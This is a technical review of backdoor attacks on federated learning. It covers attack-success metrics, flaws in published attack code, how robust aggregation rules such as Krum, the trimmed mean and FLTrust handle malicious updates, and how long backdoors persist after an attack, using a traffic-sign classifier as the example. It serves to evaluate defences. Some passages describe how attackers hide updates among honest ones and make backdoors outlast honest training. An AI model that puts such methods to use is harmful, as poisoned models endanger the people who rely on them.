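Suppose two attacks both end with an ASR of 90%. One stayed at 90% throughout the last tenth, so it averages 90% with zero spread. The other alternated between 10% and 90%, so it averages 50% with a spread of 40 points. A last-round score would make them look equally successful. Chen and colleagues calculate the same two measures for main-task accuracy.

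If honest rounds follow the attack, the tester should apply these formulas to the last tenth of the attack window, not of the whole run. Dao and colleagues do this by averaging the ASR over the last 30 of the 300 attack rounds. They also record the highest ASR in any round, which can be far above that average. Under one robust aggregation rule, an attack peaked at 100% but averaged 11% over those 30 rounds.

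Measuring the spread across rounds does not replace repeating the run with different seeds, because a run can be stable and still depend on a lucky selection of clients. Averages over the whole population can also mislead. *Decoding FL Defenses* recommends reporting accuracy separately for each client and each class. The same applies to the ASR, since a backdoor may affect some clients much more than others.

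### Errors in published tests

A sound design can still give wrong results if the code has mistakes. Dao and colleagues examined the code of published attacks and found several:

- Most attacks added the trigger after the software had rescaled the image's pixel values for the network. A real attacker has to put the trigger in the original image.
- The code for A3FL, an attack with an optimised trigger, allowed values between −2 and 2 where Dao and colleagues consider only 0 to 1 possible. The attack became much less effective when they corrected this.
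- The code for 3DFed contained a faulty version of a detector called DeepSight, which made the detector much worse at finding malicious updates.
- Neurotoxin used the same data to train the backdoor and to test it.

Lian and colleagues found that their first program mishandled some of the statistics a neural network keeps about its inputs, which ruined their tests of defences on CIFAR-10. They corrected the program and repeated all of those runs. Testers can guard against such errors before combining an attack with a defence by checking that the attack works against plain FedAvg and that the defence leaves an honest model reasonably accurate.

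The table lists common faults and how a tester can recognise them:

| Fault | Effect on the result | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers join every round | The model receives too many malicious updates | The log has far more of them than random selection would give (800 instead of about 80 for four attackers among 100 clients, with ten drawn per round for 200 rounds) |
| The ASR includes images from the target class | Correct answers count as successes | A clean model's ASR is close to the target class's share of the test set |
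| The tester reports only the last round | A brief peak can pass for a lasting success | The last value is far from the average over the last tenth |
| Test images come from the poisoned training data | The model may only have memorised those images | The ASR drops on images that no client has trained on |
| The software adds the trigger after rescaling | The trigger may contain values that no image can have | The ASR drops when the tester saves the triggered image as an ordinary file and reloads it |

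DarkFed's attack success rates on CIFAR-10 count images that already belong to the target class. This makes little difference with ten equally sized classes, but with only two, a perfectly accurate model with no backdoor could score 50%.

### What to vary for a data-free attacker

Both BackFed and TFLlib assume that malicious clients hold real data, so testing a data-free attack means adding a fake client to one of these designs. The most important things to vary are the ones that the DarkFed experiments left partly open:

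| What to vary | Values to test | What Li and colleagues tested |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow data | Task images for comparison, unrelated photographs, and wide, uniform and narrow noise | All of these on single models, but only unrelated photographs and wide noise in federated training |
| Share of fake clients | 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20% | 5% to 25% |
| Training stage | Early, halfway and close to final accuracy | Close to final accuracy |

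It is most important to test with attackers controlling less than 5% of clients. Raising the share from 5% to 25% increased DarkFed's attack success rate on CIFAR-10 by only three percentage points, so the attack must start to fail somewhere below 5%. Testing a share of 0.1% requires at least 1,000 simulated clients.

The choice of comparison matters more early in training, when an honest model's accuracy is still rising. An attacked model could become more accurate than it was before the attack and still be less accurate than it would have been without it. The tester should compare it with the honest run at the same round.

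Testing every combination in the table takes 60 settings, or 300 runs at five seeds per setting. Changing one thing at a time from a single baseline takes ten settings and 50 runs, but it can miss combined effects. For example, noise might work well with 20% fake clients and fail with 1%, so the tester should add a few combinations near the point where the attack begins to fail. Software that trains clients in parallel also saves time. With 100 clients per round on CIFAR-10, Dao and colleagues' program ran more than seven times as fast as the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues.

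The attack also needs tuning for each task. Li and colleagues used a learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, of 0.005 for CIFAR-10 and 0.00005 for traffic signs. A tester who used the CIFAR-10 rate for traffic signs would be using a rate 100 times higher than theirs, and might wrongly conclude that the classifier was safe.

### From 62% to four points

Suppose a tester attacks the sign classifier with an optimised patch for 300 rounds and reports an ASR of 62%. The test set has 1,000 signs, 200 of which are real speed limits, and the tester added the patch to all of them. After the last round, the model labelled 620 signs "speed limit", including 196 of the real ones. A second tester corrects the score step by step:

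| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Last round, all 1,000 signs | 620 / 1,000 = 62% |
| Leave out the 200 real speed limits | 424 / 800 = 53% |
| Average over the last 30 attack rounds | 41% |
| Same average for an optimised patch without poisoning | 33% |
| Gain from the malicious updates | 8 points |

The second tester then repeats the attack and the control with four more seeds and finds differences of +19, +1, −3 and −5 points. The average gain across all five seeds is four points, and in two of them the patch works slightly better on the honest model. This is very weak evidence of a backdoor, even though the first tester's arithmetic was correct.

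The carmaker still has a problem, because the patch fools an honestly trained model about a third of the time. A stricter aggregation rule would not solve it, since the patch works without a malicious update. The carmaker would have to make the classifier more resistant to such patterns.

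## How aggregation rules treat a malicious update

The server in the traffic-sign system cannot check what data a car trained on, but the carmaker can choose how the server combines the updates. Under FedAvg, one large update can outweigh all the others. Robust aggregation rules prevent this by shrinking large updates, taking a middle value, discarding updates far from the rest, or comparing their directions.

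A single weight is enough to show how most of these rules work. Suppose five honest cars send changes of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.3, and one malicious car sends −4. The honest changes average 1.0, but the average of all six is only 0.17. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) prove in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a client who knows the other updates can set a plain or weighted average to any value. In this example, the malicious car could make the average zero by sending −5.

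### Norm clipping

Norm clipping, or norm-bounding, limits the length of each update before averaging. With a threshold $M$, the server replaces an update $\Delta$ with

$$\Delta \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{M}{\|\Delta\|}\right)$$

For a single weight, the norm is the absolute value. A threshold of 1.3 turns −4 into −1.3, leaves the honest updates unchanged, and raises the average to 0.62. The malicious car's update still points in the wrong direction, but its magnitude is no greater than that of the largest honest update.

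The method takes little computation because the server calculates only one norm per update. It relies on harmful updates being unusually large, and the threshold must be low enough to limit them without slowing honest training. In *PVBRF-ID* (2026), which tests intrusion detection for oilfield networks, a backdoor update enlarged threefold still reached an attack success rate (ASR) of about 90% under a high threshold.

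### Median, trimmed mean and geometric median

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses two rules that treat each weight separately. The median takes the middle value, or the average of the two middle values if the number of clients is even. In this example, the median is 0.95. The trimmed mean discards a fixed number of values at each end and averages the rest. Here it discards −4 and 1.3, which gives an average of 0.925.

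Both rules need an honest majority, and the trimmed mean must also discard at least as many values at each end as there are malicious clients in the round. In the example threat model, with 20 fakes among 100 clients and 20 clients per round, the number of fakes per round averages four, but 36% of rounds have more. To cover 99% of rounds, the server would have to discard eight values at each end and keep only four of the 20.

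Yin and colleagues prove their guarantees for clients whose data all come from the same distribution. If each of $m$ clients has $n$ examples and a share $\alpha$ of the clients is malicious, the trimmed mean's error is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

Adding clients shrinks only the second term, so if some clients are malicious, part of the error remains unless each client has more data.

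This expression also leaves out the number of weights, $d$. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), under weaker assumptions about honest updates, the worst-case error of both rules is about $\sqrt{d}$ times the best achievable, or about 3,200 times for a network with ten million weights. The error grows with $d$ because a shift too small to stand out in any one weight can add up to a large change across millions of them.

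The geometric median avoids this weight-by-weight treatment by considering each update as a whole. It is the point $v$ with the smallest total distance to all updates:

$$\min_v \sum_{k=1}^{m} \|v - \Delta_k\|$$

The ordinary average minimises the sum of squared distances, so a distant update has much more influence on it. For a single weight, the geometric median is the same as the ordinary median.

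*Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) introduces RFA, a method that uses the geometric median. The geometric median has no simple formula, so the server approximates it with repeated weighted averages. At each step, a client's weight is inversely proportional to its distance from the current estimate. *FedSECA* (2024), which sets out this calculation, uses three steps. In the example, the estimate starts at the mean of 0.17. The first step cuts the malicious car's share of the weight from 17% to less than 4% and raises the estimate to 0.79. The next two steps raise it to 0.83 and 0.86.

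RFA works with secure aggregation because every step is a weighted average, but it needs about three times as much communication as FedAvg. It also assumes that all clients, including those that send harmful updates, follow the aggregation protocol. An attacker who modifies the client software could break this assumption.

RFA tolerates malicious clients with up to half of the total weight. If their share is $\theta$, the exact geometric median is at most

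$$\frac{2(1-\theta)}{1-2\theta}$$

times as far from any reference point, such as the average honest update, as the farthest honest update is. This factor is 2.25 for a malicious share of 10% and 6 for a share of 40%. RFA therefore rules out arbitrarily large errors, but a backdoor may need only a small change.

### Krum and Multi-Krum

Krum selects one update and discards the others. Blanchard and colleagues show that two malicious clients can defeat a simpler rule, which selects the update with the smallest total squared distance to the rest. One client sends an extreme update that shifts the centre of the updates, and the other sends an update at the shifted centre.

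Krum avoids this problem by counting only the nearest updates. If the server expects at most $f$ malicious updates among $n$, the score of update $i$ is

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{nearest } n-f-2} \|\Delta_i - \Delta_j\|^2$$

and the server adopts the update with the lowest score. In the example, $n = 6$ and $f = 1$, so each score counts three neighbours. The update of 0.9 has three neighbours at a distance of 0.1, which gives it the lowest score, 0.03. The score of −4 is about 72. Krum therefore changes the weight by 0.9.

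Multi-Krum averages several updates with low scores. In the example, the four lowest-scoring updates average 0.925. Engineers often prefer Multi-Krum to Krum because it performs better, but Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) first proved it robust in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. Their bounds for Multi-Krum are never worse than those for Krum, and are better under realistic conditions.

Both rules compare every pair of updates, which takes 45 distances for ten clients and 499,500 for 1,000. Krum's proof requires $n > 2f + 2$ and honest updates drawn from the same distribution. Those updates must also be close to the true gradient they estimate. With ten clients, one of them malicious, an honest update's typical distance from the gradient must be less than about 21% of the gradient's length.

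That condition is unlikely to hold late in training. Li and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that honest updates become nearly perpendicular to one another after the first few rounds, so their differences are much larger than their similarities. Krum may still work when the condition fails, but its guarantee no longer applies.

### Robust learning rate and FLTrust

With the robust learning rate (RLR), the server measures agreement on each weight by counting how many clients would raise it and how many would lower it. If the difference reaches a threshold, the server applies the average change as usual. Otherwise, it applies the average with the opposite sign. The reasoning is that malicious clients all push the weights that matter for the backdoor in the same direction, while honest clients disagree about them, so reversing the change undoes the attack.

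In the example, five cars would raise the weight and one would lower it, a difference of four. With a threshold of three, the weight rises by 0.17. With a threshold of five, it falls by 0.17, even though every honest car would raise it. RLR therefore works badly when honest clients often disagree about weights that matter for the main task, which is more likely with non-IID data.

FLTrust gives the server a reference of its own. The server trains the global model on a small, clean dataset to obtain an update $\Delta_0$. Each client's trust score $S_k$ is the cosine similarity between its update and $\Delta_0$, or zero if the similarity is negative. The server then rescales every update to the length of $\Delta_0$ and weights it by its score:

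$$\frac{\sum_k S_k \, \frac{\|\Delta_0\|}{\|\Delta_k\|}\, \Delta_k}{\sum_k S_k}$$

If the server's own update is +1.0, FLTrust gives the malicious −4 a trust score of 0, and the result is exactly 1.0. This example makes FLTrust look better than it is, because a single weight can only move up or down, whereas an update to two weights can partly agree with the server's. Suppose the second weight matters only for the backdoor. The server and five honest cars each compute the update (1, 0), and the malicious car sends (0.8, 0.6). The malicious update gets a trust score of 0.8, and FLTrust changes the second weight by 0.083, compared with 0.1 under FedAvg.

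FLTrust does not require an honest majority of clients, but it needs clean data that represent the task. A carmaker can collect such data by photographing road signs, though other operators may have chosen federated learning because they could not.

### Updates that look honest

The table shows what happens in the example when the malicious car sends a less extreme value.

| Rule | Malicious update −4 | Malicious update 0.5 | Malicious update 0.95 |
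|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Clipping at 1.3 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Median | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.975 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.96 |
| Krum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 |

Replacing −4 with 0.5 raises the mean to 0.92 but leaves the median, trimmed mean and Krum results unchanged. The median and trimmed mean stay the same because the malicious value is still the lowest, and the Krum result stays the same because that value is not among the nearest neighbours of 0.9.

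The malicious update, 0.95, lies among the honest updates. Clipping does not change it, and the trimmed mean keeps it. Krum selects it as its only output because it is closer to its neighbours than any honest update is.

A change of 0.95 to a single weight is harmless, but a real update changes millions of weights. It can contain a backdoor and still be as close to the honest updates as they are to one another. These rules limit how far an extreme update can move the model, but they cannot identify a malicious update that lies among honest ones.

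### Attack success rates in BackFed

Dao and colleagues tested most of these rules in BackFed, where 10% of clients are malicious and hold real task data, using a fixed patch as the trigger. In the repeated attack, malicious clients sent updates of natural size whenever the server selected them. In the single-round attack, they all sent enlarged updates in the same round. The table shows the average ASR over the last 30 rounds of the attack window.

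| Rule | Repeated, CIFAR-10 | Repeated, FEMNIST | Single round, CIFAR-10 | Single round, FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 58% | 65% | 99% | 88% |
| Norm clipping | 49% | 67% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Median | 60% | 26% | 50% | 0.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 83% | 86% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| RFA | 81% | 99% | 23% | 0.5% |
| Krum | 5% | 0.2% | 76% | 0.6% |
| RLR | 11% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% |

Norm clipping and the trimmed mean stopped the enlarged updates but gave little or no protection against the repeated attack. Dao and colleagues explain that the malicious clients poisoned only part of each training batch, so their updates differed only slightly from honest ones. RLR gave less protection than its 11% ASR suggests, because the ASR reached 100% in at least one round.

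Krum's success against the repeated attack also depended on the trigger. When the triggers were rare real inputs instead of a patch, the attack's ASR under Krum was 33% on CIFAR-10 and 97% on FEMNIST. IBA, an attack that trains a network to generate the trigger, reached 100% on CIFAR-10 under every rule in the table except RLR, where it reached 61%. Optimised triggers already had an ASR of up to 60% before any poisoning, so RLR may have blocked most of the effect that poisoning added.

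The rules rank differently in other experiments. On the intrusion data in *PVBRF-ID*, the trimmed mean held the ASR to about 5%, while a norm limit alone let it reach 100%. Under Multi-Krum, the ASR averaged 40% over ten seeds, but the attack succeeded completely with some seeds and almost never with others.

The number of clients matters too. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) tests a system with four clients. The ASR was 95% with FedAvg, 50% with the trimmed mean or the median, and 6% with Krum. The trimmed mean and the median gave the same result because removing the highest and lowest of four values leaves the middle two, whose average is the median. Krum had the lowest ASR even though its guarantee requires at least five clients when one is malicious.

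Lian and colleagues tested a weaker attacker, who controlled four of 100 clients, with ten clients drawn per round. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was 71% with clipping and added noise, 21% with FLTrust and 9% with Multi-Krum. FLTrust gave some weight to 64% of the malicious updates, but this was not enough for the backdoor to succeed consistently.

Zhang and colleagues benchmarked seven attacks on MNIST, with every client taking part in every round. The average ASR was 77% with the plain average, 76% with clipping, 69% with the trimmed mean, 63% with RFA, 42% with the median, 33% with Multi-Krum, 29% with Krum and 19% with FLTrust.

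In these tests, clipping did little against small repeated updates, while Krum or Multi-Krum usually did better. Results for the trimmed mean varied most, from almost complete protection to a higher attack success rate (ASR) than FedAvg.

### Why a robust rule can do worse than the average

A robust rule can increase the ASR by discarding honest updates that would have weakened the backdoor. Suppose the backdoor in the sign classifier requires one weight to be higher, and two of six cars are malicious. Each malicious car sends +0.1. Three honest cars have no relevant images and send 0. The fourth honest car has images of real stop signs with yellow stickers, correctly labelled "stop", so it sends a correction of −0.5.

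The average is −0.05, which weakens the backdoor. The trimmed mean discards the most useful honest update, the correction, as an outlier, along with one of the malicious updates. The remaining four values average +0.025, so the weight moves in the attacker's direction. The geometric median can have the same effect because it reduces the influence of distant updates.

This may explain the high ASR under trimmed mean and RFA in BackFed, but Dao and colleagues did not test it. Part of the gap may also exist because only some rules scale each round's change by a server learning rate, which BackFed sets to 0.1.

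### Why Krum fails when attackers agree

Krum was the best rule against repeated attacks on CIFAR-10 but one of the worst against the enlarged updates. Dao and colleagues explain that the enlarged updates were far from the honest ones but close to one another, so Krum selected one of them. Because Krum discards all other updates, that one alone determined the change to the model.

However, this can only happen if most of the updates in a round are malicious. With ten clients, Krum requires $f$ to be at most three, and with $f = 3$ each score uses the distances to the five nearest updates. If six clients all send −4, each has five identical neighbours and a score of zero. If fewer than six sent −4, each of their scores would include at least one long distance to an honest update.

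The explanation by Dao and colleagues is incomplete. A malicious majority was possible in the CIFAR-10 test, because ten of the 100 clients were malicious and each round had ten places, but such a majority should also have defeated the trimmed mean, which held the ASR below 1%. The reversal also occurred only on CIFAR-10. On the other dataset, FEMNIST, Krum held the ASR to 0.6%.

### The cost to honest clients with unusual data

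Robust rules can also make a model less accurate when nobody attacks it. The table compares results from two studies that trained models without attackers. Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated 1,000 clients with non-IID CIFAR-10 data, and Dao and colleagues trained a model from scratch under each rule, apparently on FEMNIST.

| Rule | Accuracy, Shejwalkar and colleagues | Accuracy, Dao and colleagues |
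|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 86.6% | 74.8% |
| Norm clipping | 86.6% | 73.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% | 70.8% |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% | – |
| RFA | 84.6% | 68.9% |
| Median | 84.2% | 54.1% |
| Krum | 46.9% | 68.2% |
| RLR | – | 27.9% |

Norm clipping reduces accuracy only slightly in both tests. Krum reduces it by 40 points in one of them, which is unsurprising because Krum uses only one client's update per round. The median reduces it by two points in one test but 21 in the other, so an operator cannot assume that a published figure applies to its own task.

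Overall accuracy may also hide which clients an aggregation rule harms. In the six-car example, the trimmed mean discards the honest update of 1.3 along with −4. If that car is the only one driving in snow, the model may never learn to recognise snow-covered signs, and a test set with few such images would hardly reveal the failure.

Multi-Krum discards honest updates even in rounds without an attacker. Lian and colleagues set it to expect two malicious updates per round, but with four malicious clients among 100, about 65% of rounds have none.

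Some aggregation rules also protect less well when clients' data differ. In one set of MNIST tests by Zhang and colleagues, switching from similar to differing client data raised the average ASR from 20% to 46% with Krum and from 19% to 55% with Multi-Krum. With FLTrust it fell from 21% to 14%, perhaps because FLTrust compares updates with a clean reference instead of with one another.

### What these results say about data-free attacks

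DarkFed, the data-free attack by Li and colleagues, reaches an ASR of 99% against both FedAvg and norm clipping. They did not test it against the median, trimmed mean, RFA, Krum, Multi-Krum, RLR or FLTrust. All the results above for those rules come from attackers with real task data.

The same arithmetic applies to data-free attacks, because each rule depends only on the updates, not the data behind them. Clipping limits a fake client's update just as it limits a compromised client's, and the trimmed mean fails in the same way if the server discards too few values. However, updates made without data may lie in a different position relative to honest ones.

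FLTrust might give a fake client's update a low trust score because the update does not improve the main task, whereas a compromised client's update can partly improve it.

Krum and Multi-Krum could be less effective against DarkFed, because it deliberately keeps its updates small. Suppose all honest updates have a length of 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The squared distance between any two is 2, but the squared distance from each to an update near zero is only about 1. The small update would therefore have a lower score than the honest ones. This is a prediction from geometry and needs testing with real models.

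The share of malicious clients also matters, because a rule that works against 4% may fail against 20%, whether or not the attackers have task data. DarkFed's main tests use 20% fake clients, while BackFed uses 10% malicious clients and Lian and colleagues use 4%. Norm clipping stopped two attacks in which 1% of clients were malicious and used real data, but DarkFed's tests go no lower than 5%.

### Choosing a rule

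The choice depends mainly on what the server has access to, how much data differ between clients, and whether the operator has its own clean data.

| Situation | Rule to try first | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Many clients, of which very few are likely to be malicious | Norm clipping | Whether the threshold is close to the size of honest updates |
| Secure aggregation hides individual updates | RFA | Whether the system can afford three times the communication and trust clients to follow the protocol |
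| A small group of organisations with similar data | Multi-Krum | Whether every round has more than $2f + 2$ clients |
| The operator has clean, representative data | FLTrust | Whether the data include rare conditions, such as snow |

The median and trimmed mean help against faulty clients and crude attacks, but the evidence that they stop backdoors is too mixed to rely on. Krum and RLR performed well against some repeated attacks but can reduce accuracy too much for practical use.

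For rules that need an estimate of $f$, the operator should base it on a round that happens to sample unusually many malicious clients, rather than an average round. The operator should then test the chosen rule against both a single round of enlarged updates and a long series of small ones, since several rules stop only one of these attacks.

The carmaker could start with norm clipping and compare it with FLTrust, using its own photographs of road signs as FLTrust's clean dataset. If FLTrust lowers the ASR of repeated attacks without making the classifier worse in snow or at night, it is probably worth the work of keeping those photographs up to date.

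## How long a backdoor lasts after the attacker stops

A backdoor can have a high attack success rate (ASR) during an attack and still be missing from the finished model. Suppose fake cars take part in training the sign classifier from round 2,000 to round 2,300, and the carmaker installs the model after round 3,000. Drivers are exposed only to what remains of the backdoor after 700 rounds of honest training. Persistence is how well a backdoor survives such rounds, and ranking attacks by persistence can give a different order from ranking them by ASR during the attack. In one test by Lian and colleagues, a single attacker had a higher ASR than a group of four right after the last malicious update, but a lower ASR 100 honest rounds later.

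Researchers usually measure persistence as a lifespan, the number of rounds after the attack for which the ASR stays above a threshold, most often 50%. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) defines lifespan in words as the first round in which the ASR drops below the threshold, but its formula gives the last round above it. If the ASR falls to 45% after ten rounds and briefly returns to 55% after 80, the lifespan is about ten by the wording and 80 by the formula.

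Lifespan also ignores any ASR below the threshold. A backdoor that works on 45% of stop signs is still dangerous, but its lifespan is zero at the usual threshold. *STAIN-FL* (2026) uses a stricter measure, the number of rounds until the ASR settles below 25%, and also records how much the ASR fluctuates after the attack.

### Why honest training erases a backdoor

Honest clients weaken the backdoor without knowing it exists, because they keep adjusting the weights that carry it. After Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted a backdoor with one enlarged update, its ASR declined gradually over the next 95 rounds.

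Zhang, Panda and colleagues use a single weight to explain how long a backdoor lasts. Suppose the attacker has raised the weight from 0.50 to 0.60. If the main task also uses this weight, an honest update may lower it again in any later round, so the attacker's change is less likely to survive as more rounds pass. The change is more likely to last if the main task hardly uses the weight.

Dai and Li (2023), in *Chameleon*, tested which of the honest clients' images erase a backdoor. They replaced a CIFAR-10 model with one that classified cars in front of vertically striped walls as birds. Then they removed certain images from the honest clients' data and continued training. The backdoor lasted much longer when they removed all ordinary cars, and faded sooner when they removed all birds. Removing other classes made very little difference.

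The proposed explanation is that the network represents a car in front of a striped wall much like any other car, so training on ordinary cars pulls both towards the label "car". Training on birds partly refreshes the backdoor because birds carry its target label. In the sign classifier, training on plain stop signs should therefore weaken the backdoor, while training on real speed limit signs should help to preserve it.

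This also fits an earlier finding by Bagdasaryan and colleagues that a backdoor using striped walls lasted longer than one using green cars. They suspect that green cars are closer to honest clients' data, so honest updates overwrite that backdoor more easily. In word prediction, backdoors faded faster if their triggers were common phrases.

### A toy model of forgetting

How quickly the model forgets the backdoor also depends on the server learning rate, $\eta$, which the operator controls. Many servers multiply the average update by $\eta$ before adding it to the global model, so at $\eta = 0.1$ the server applies a tenth of the average.

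A toy model shows what this does to a backdoor. It is an illustration with invented numbers and does not describe any particular experiment. Let $b$ be the backdoor's strength, which changes in each round by

$$\eta\,\big(f g - (1-f)\,r\,b\big)$$

Here $f$ is the fraction of updates that are malicious, $g$ is the strength of the malicious updates, and $r$ is the forgetting rate, the fraction of the backdoor that a round with no malicious updates removes at $\eta = 1$.

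During a long attack, $b$ rises until the push and the forgetting cancel out, at the level

$$b^* = \frac{f g}{(1-f)\,r}$$

The server learning rate does not appear in this formula, so it does not affect the level the backdoor eventually reaches. After the attack stops, $f$ is zero and each round multiplies $b$ by $1 - \eta r$. The table uses $f = 0.1$, $g = 1$ and $r = 0.2$.

| | $\eta = 1$ | $\eta = 0.5$ | $\eta = 0.1$ |
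|---|---|---|---|
| Level reached in a long attack | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Share of that level reached in 20 rounds | 98% | 85% | 30% |
| Half-life after the attack | 3 rounds | 7 rounds | 34 rounds |

A low rate therefore protects the model against a brief attack but makes it slow to recover from a long one.

The toy model also shows why the ASR at the end of an attack is a poor guide to how long the backdoor will last. Suppose the trigger works on half of all images when $b$ is 0.28. A backdoor that starts at $b = 0.56$ takes one half-life to fall to that level, and one that starts at $b = 1.12$ takes two. Both might begin with an ASR close to 100%, because the ASR cannot rise once the trigger works on every image.

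Dao and colleagues tested how the server learning rate affects a backdoor in BackFed, with a fixed patch as the trigger and FedAvg as the aggregation rule. As in the toy model, a higher rate made the backdoor appear and disappear faster. At a rate of 0.1, it built up more slowly but lasted longer. They recommend a rate between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise.

The higher rate also gave a higher ASR during the attack, although the toy model predicts the same final level for both rates. The 300 attack rounds may have been too few for the backdoor to reach its full strength at the low rate, which would happen if real forgetting were much slower than the invented value of $r$ suggests.

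### Lifespans in BackFed

After the 300 attack rounds, Dao and colleagues ran 300 honest rounds, so the longest lifespan they could record was 299. The table shows the results for the fixed patch. The ASR is the average over the last 30 attack rounds, and the lifespan uses a threshold of 50%.

| Rule | CIFAR-10: ASR | CIFAR-10: lifespan | FEMNIST: ASR | FEMNIST: lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 58% | 263 | 65% | 48 |
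| Norm clipping | 49% | 127 | 67% | 51 |
| RLR | 11% | 97 | 0.2% | 0 |
| RFA | 81% | 70 | 99% | 156 |
| FoolsGold | 87% | 30 | 98% | 130 |
| Trimmed mean | 83% | 20 | 86% | 49 |
| Median | 60% | 6 | 26% | 0 |
| Krum | 5% | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |

On FEMNIST, the backdoors with the highest ASR generally lasted longest, as would be expected if they started further above the threshold. On CIFAR-10, the two longest-lasting backdoors were fairly weak. The backdoor under FedAvg worked on only 58% of images when the attack ended, but its ASR stayed above 50% for 263 rounds, whereas the backdoor under the trimmed mean started at 83% and lasted only 20 rounds.

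Different server learning rates could explain why backdoors faded faster under the median and trimmed mean than under FedAvg and clipping, so the results don't establish that the median and trimmed mean help a model recover. On CIFAR-10, the ASR never exceeded 71% under FedAvg or 59% under clipping, and both backdoors faded slowly, which is typical of a low server learning rate. Under RFA, FoolsGold, the trimmed mean and the median, the ASR peaked above 90% and then fell quickly, which is typical of a high one.

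Dao and colleagues set the rate to 0.1 for "defenses that involve a server learning rate", but they do not list these rules, and their appendix refers readers to the code for detailed settings. The comparison between rules is therefore unreliable until someone repeats it with the same rate for all of them. Different rates cannot fully explain the results, since the backdoor lasted longest under RFA on FEMNIST, where a high rate should have shortened its lifespan.

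Some of the lifespans are also fragile. Under clipping, the average ASR on CIFAR-10 was already slightly below 50% at the end of the attack, so a small shift could have cut the lifespan from 127 rounds to zero. The 97-round lifespan under RLR is even stranger, because the average ASR was 11% just before the attack stopped. The ASR must have jumped at the very end of the attack or risen again afterwards.

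Results for text vary even more. Dao and colleagues planted a backdoor in a next-word model trained on Reddit posts, and its ASR stayed above 95% for all 200 honest rounds that followed. Zhang, Panda and colleagues tested an ordinary backdoor in the same kind of network, also trained on Reddit posts, and its ASR fell below 50% after 11 rounds and reached zero after 24.

Several differences between the attacks could explain this gap. With 10% of clients malicious and 100 clients per round, the attackers in BackFed sent about 2,000 enlarged updates over 200 rounds. Zhang, Panda and colleagues gave their attacker as few as 40 updates, and their server limited the size of each one. Their triggers also included common phrases, while BackFed used an unusual sentence about pasta.

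### Attacks designed to last

Because honest updates cause the forgetting, an attacker who wants a durable backdoor has to put it in weights that those updates barely change. Most of the change in a typical round falls on a small share of the weights, so in Neurotoxin the malicious client avoids changing the weights that moved most in the previous round.

Zhang, Panda and colleagues also found that Neurotoxin's finished backdoor was less sensitive to small changes in the weights than an ordinary one, which fits its longer life. But when the server added a little random noise to the model, Neurotoxin's lifespan fell from 70 rounds to 41, a larger relative loss than the ordinary attack's drop from 17 to 13. The noise reaches every weight, including those that honest clients rarely change.

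Chameleon uses the finding about cars and birds by having the malicious client train the network to process triggered images much like images of the target class and unlike images of their original class. Ordinary car images then weaken the backdoor less, and bird images do more to maintain it.

The table compares lifespans at a threshold of 50%. The server limited the size of updates in every test.

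| Test | Ordinary attack | Neurotoxin | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Panda and colleagues: Reddit, 10 clients per round | 11 | 67 | – |
| Zhang, Panda and colleagues: Reddit, 100 clients per round | 56 | 154 | – |
| Dai and Li: CIFAR-100, no further defence | 133 | 112 | 661 |
| Dai and Li: CIFAR-100 with Krum | 57 | 53 | 72 |
| Dai and Li: CIFAR-100 with FLAME | 17 | 30 | 102 |

Neurotoxin clearly outlasted the ordinary attack in its creators' tests, but it did slightly worse in two of the three tests by Dai and Li. Chameleon did best in all three, though its advantage nearly disappeared under Krum.

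Lifespans also depend on the network and the data. When Dai and Li switched from an 18-layer network to a 34-layer one, the time that Neurotoxin's ASR stayed above 40% fell from 221 rounds to 7, and Chameleon's fell from 1,120 to 567. As client data became more uneven, Chameleon's lifespan at the 50% threshold dropped from 661 rounds to 261 and then rose to 393. Because lifespans vary this much, a lifespan measured in one setup is a poor guide to how long the same attack would last in another.

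How honest clients train also affects how long a backdoor lasts. FedProx, a variant of FedAvg, penalizes each client's model for moving far from the global model. Under FedProx, the lifespan of Chameleon's backdoor increased from 661 rounds to 1,522. In the toy model, smaller honest updates mean a lower forgetting rate.

Dao and colleagues found that Neurotoxin and Chameleon work better when all malicious clients share one dataset. If each client has its own data, the clients choose different weights to avoid, or learn different ways of processing the trigger. Their combined updates then affect more of the weights that honest clients use, so the model forgets the backdoor more easily.

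A third approach is to predict what honest clients will do. In *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022), the malicious client simulates several future rounds on its own data and chooses the update whose backdoor best survives them. The server selected the attacker in 100 of the first 500 rounds, chosen at random. Only 100 of the 20,000 updates were malicious, but the ASR at the end of training was 60%, compared with 20% for an ordinary attack.

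An attacker can also choose triggers that honest clients rarely see. Dao and colleagues conclude that backdoors based on rare real inputs, known as edge cases, generally outlast those based on a fixed patch. They attribute this to the model having to memorise an arbitrary patch, whereas it can learn more general features from real objects.

Their results only partly support this. On FEMNIST, the edge-case backdoor lasted 198 rounds under FedAvg, compared with 48 for the patch, but it did not last as long as the patch under RFA, FoolsGold and the trimmed mean. On CIFAR-10, its lifespan under FedAvg was zero because its ASR had barely reached 50%.

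### Long lifespans without a backdoor

The longest lifespans belong to attacks that optimise their triggers. With IBA, for example, the lifespan in BackFed reached the maximum of 299 rounds under every rule on both datasets, except for RLR on CIFAR-10. Three studies report even longer survival:

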